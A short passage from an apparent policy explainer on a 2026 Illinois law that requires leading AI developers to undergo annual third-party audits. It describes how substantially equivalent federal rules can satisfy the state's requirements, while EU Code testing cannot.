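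In July 2026, Illinois instead required leading developers to undergo annual third-party audits. Its law gives federal rules a larger role than the other two do. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that designated federal rules can satisfy the state's requirements on incident reporting, risk mitigation and audits if they are at least substantially equivalent. That provision covers only federal rules, so a company that had paid for outside testing under the EU Code would still need the Illinois audit.
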